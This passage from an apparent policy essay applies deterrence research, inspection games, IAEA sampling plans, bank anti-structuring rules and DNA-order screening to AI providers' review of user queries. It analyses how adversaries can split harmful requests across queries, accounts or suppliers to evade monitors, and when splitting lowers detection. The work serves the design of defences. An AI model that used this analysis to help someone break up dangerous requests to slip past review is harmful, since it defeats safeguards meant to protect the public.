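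Would-be offenders respond to the risk they perceive, which may be far from the true risk. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a bulletin based on another of Nagin's essays, advises that even very harsh punishment is ineffective if criminals see only a slim chance of being caught. By the condition above, an adversary who believes that chance is 1% will go ahead unless they would lose more than 99 times as much if caught as they hope to gain. The bulletin adds that police deter crime when they strengthen criminals' perception that they will be caught.

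A patrol car makes people think they might be caught because they can see it. Users can't see query review, but publicity can partly make up for that. A Minnesota newspaper ran a story about people upset by the audit letter, and Coleman thought it had probably made the threat of an audit more credible. News that a chatbot's logs had led to a conviction might do the same for an AI provider's threat of review. Nagin lists measuring perceived sanctions as a research priority, and providers could start by asking users how much of their traffic they think people read.

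This research mostly covers common crimes, many of them impulsive, whereas a patient adversary plans for months. Such a person may give more weight to a distant prison sentence than a burglar does, but also has more time to work out how little the provider reads.

### People playing the inspection game

Police forces and tax offices do not change their methods one at a time, so it is hard to tell from their records how inspectors and the people they inspect react to each other. Laboratory games can separate these reactions. In the equilibrium of the inspection game, a heavier punishment reduces inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) describes an experiment designed to test this prediction, and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports results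 from 196 people.

The players first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in groups of four. Each group had two people who could steal from each other and two inspectors, one for each potential thief. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to check for a theft and received 10 if there had been one. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups began with the mild punishment and others with the harsh one.

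The harsher punishment cut the odds that a given player would steal by about two-thirds, whereas in equilibrium people would have stolen half the time under either punishment. Inspectors checked less often under the harsher punishment, but the drop was smaller than the predicted fall from 83% to 20%.

The two departures are consistent with each other. Theft gains 5 points and carries a 25-point penalty, so it breaks even when inspectors look 20% of the time. If they look 30% of the time out of caution, the average theft loses 2.5 points. Under the mild punishment, theft breaks even at an inspection rate of 83%, so inspectors who look 70% of the time leave thieves an average profit of 0.8 points. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists. In simulations, they added random errors to how players learned and made decisions to see what kind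 of imperfection could produce these results.

AI companies are unlikely to adjust perfectly either, so heavier sanctions should deter some adversaries. However, the experiment's conditions favoured deterrence more than real review would. Players learned after every round whether their inspector had looked, so they could improve their estimate of the risk. A user doesn't find out whether they were reviewed until the provider acts, and someone planning a single attack has no earlier rounds to learn from.

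*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo and colleagues, 2014) compared fining violators with rewarding people whom an inspection finds to be honest. When the inspector collects the fines and pays the rewards, theory predicts that fines reduce violations and rewards increase them, because rewards make inspection more expensive, so inspectors look less often and more people cheat. In the experiment, fines reduced violations, but rewards had a much weaker effect than predicted. A provider that gave users higher limits after a clean review would therefore probably not cause a large increase in misuse, but the experiment gives no reason to expect such rewards to replace bans.

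### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

Nuclear inspectors look for violations by states, which have far more patience and money than most criminals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states have not secretly removed nuclear material from their declared stocks. It plans its inspections to have a chosen probability of detecting the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive.

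Inspectors group similar items together. Suppose that a group has *N* items and that a state would have to empty *m* of them to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors measure *n* items at random and always recognise an empty one, they miss all *m* with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this equal to the tolerated miss probability *e* gives the sample size:

n = N(1 − e^(1/m))

This is the formula for query review, where n/N is the review rate and *m* is the number of harmful queries. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula also approximates the exact probability.

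*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) works through an example of an enrichment plant with invented but realistic numbers. One group has 700 cylinders, each holding 5,333 kg of depleted uranium. A significant quantity is 20,000 kg, so a state would have to remove nearly all the uranium from four cylinders to obtain one. Inspectors would need to measure 112 cylinders to have a 50% chance of detecting this. The plan in the example measures 29, which gives a 16% chance.

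A state could instead take a little from many cylinders. The inspectors measure 14 cylinders with a typical error of 15%, ten with an error of 10% and five with an error of 0.5%. They raise an alarm when a measurement falls short of the declared amount by more than three times the typical error. Putting these figures into the formulas that Bevill and colleagues give produces the following results for the same 20,000 kg:

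| Cylinders the state takes from | Taken from each | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,000 kg | 16% |
| 8 | 2,500 kg | 24% |
| 50 | 400 kg | 32% |
| 700 | 29 kg | 16% |

At first, spreading the theft across more cylinders makes detection more likely, because inspectors have more chances to pick a cylinder with something missing. It helps the state only once each loss is small enough to fall within the measurement error of the best instrument. An adversary who breaks a request into smaller ones faces the same trade-off. Each extra query gives the reviewer another chance to catch the adversary, so splitting helps only if each piece looks much more innocent than the whole request.

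The IAEA calculates the chance of detection for many such strategies and reports the lowest. AI providers could likewise report their monitors' catch rate against the best disguise their testers found, instead of the average catch rate.

The lowest chance of detection falls further when the state can combine material from different groups. The example plant also has cylinders of natural and enriched uranium. A state that took everything from one group would face at least a 13% chance of detection, but Bevill and colleagues find that it could reduce this to 11.2% by taking most of the material from enriched stock and the rest from depleted stock. Inspectors who had planned for each group separately would have overestimated their protection. An AI provider that sets separate review rates for biology and chemistry could make the same mistake about a project that needs both.

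Adding up small discrepancies helps inspectors catch thefts that no single measurement can reveal. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* analyses inspections that test both each item in a sample and the total difference across the sample, and finds the total better at exposing many small falsifications. In the last row of the table, the five precise measurements have a 12% chance of raising an alarm if inspectors judge each one separately. If inspectors average the five and set an equally strict threshold, the chance rises to 27%, assuming the errors are independent. The running-total test for accounts uses the same principle.

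Slow theft also leaves evidence. If a state empties four cylinders and keeps false records, the material is still missing at later inspections. Ten independent inspections, each with a 16% chance of detecting the loss, would together detect it more than 80% of the time, though perhaps too late to prevent a weapon. An AI provider can recheck past use only while it keeps its records.

Inspectors also have a declaration to check against, which AI providers lack. They know how many cylinders there should be and how much each should contain. Unlike an AI user, a state cannot open a new account, but it can build a secret plant that inspectors never visit, much as an adversary can run an open model at home. Safeguards offer a well-developed method of planning inspections. The IAEA lists deterrence among its aims, but there is little measured evidence that the inspections deter anyone.

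### Deposits and orders in small pieces

American banks have long dealt with customers who split one suspicious act into several ordinary ones. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so people with money to hide have a reason to deposit less at a time. In response, banks add up each customer's cash deposits for the day and report suspicious patterns of smaller deposits. Congress also made it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report, even if the money is legal.

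Under the law, prosecutors don't have to prove where the cash came from. An AI provider could similarly ban anyone who opens several accounts to get around its limits, without showing that any query was dangerous. Anthropic's location-based bans in the toxin cases worked this way.

Such a rule also catches innocent people. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,000 every few days because that is what the shop takes in. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service had used the law mainly to seize money from people who had earned it legally. In 2019 Congress restricted these seizures to money that came from a crime or that someone had split up to conceal another crime. An AI provider that punished users just for splitting their activity across accounts would also face complaints from people who keep separate accounts for work and home.

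Banks can detect splitting more easily than AI providers can because they know their customers and can add up the money. Nine deposits of $9,000, for example, total $81,000. A reviewer has no common unit for adding up nine chemistry questions, which together might contribute to a weapon or a school project.

Banks also see only their own customers' deposits, and the same gap exists among companies that make DNA to order. These companies can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism, but each company sees only its own orders, so a buyer can divide an order among several of them. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers split orders for fragments of a dangerous virus, and 36 shipped them.

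That is a much worse result than most of the monitors in the previous sections achieved on split requests, even though the companies had more information. A DNA supplier has a delivery address and a payment, and it has days between the order and the shipment to ask questions. But screening was largely voluntary, and a supplier that ships a harmless-looking fragment may have broken no rule. Because the buyers were researchers with nothing to fear, the test could measure only whether companies would stop an order, not whether screening deters real adversaries.

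In 2024 the White House issued rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace those rules. Stricter screening would help each supplier recognise a dangerous fragment, but someone would also have to compare suppliers' records to recognise an order that a buyer has divided among them.
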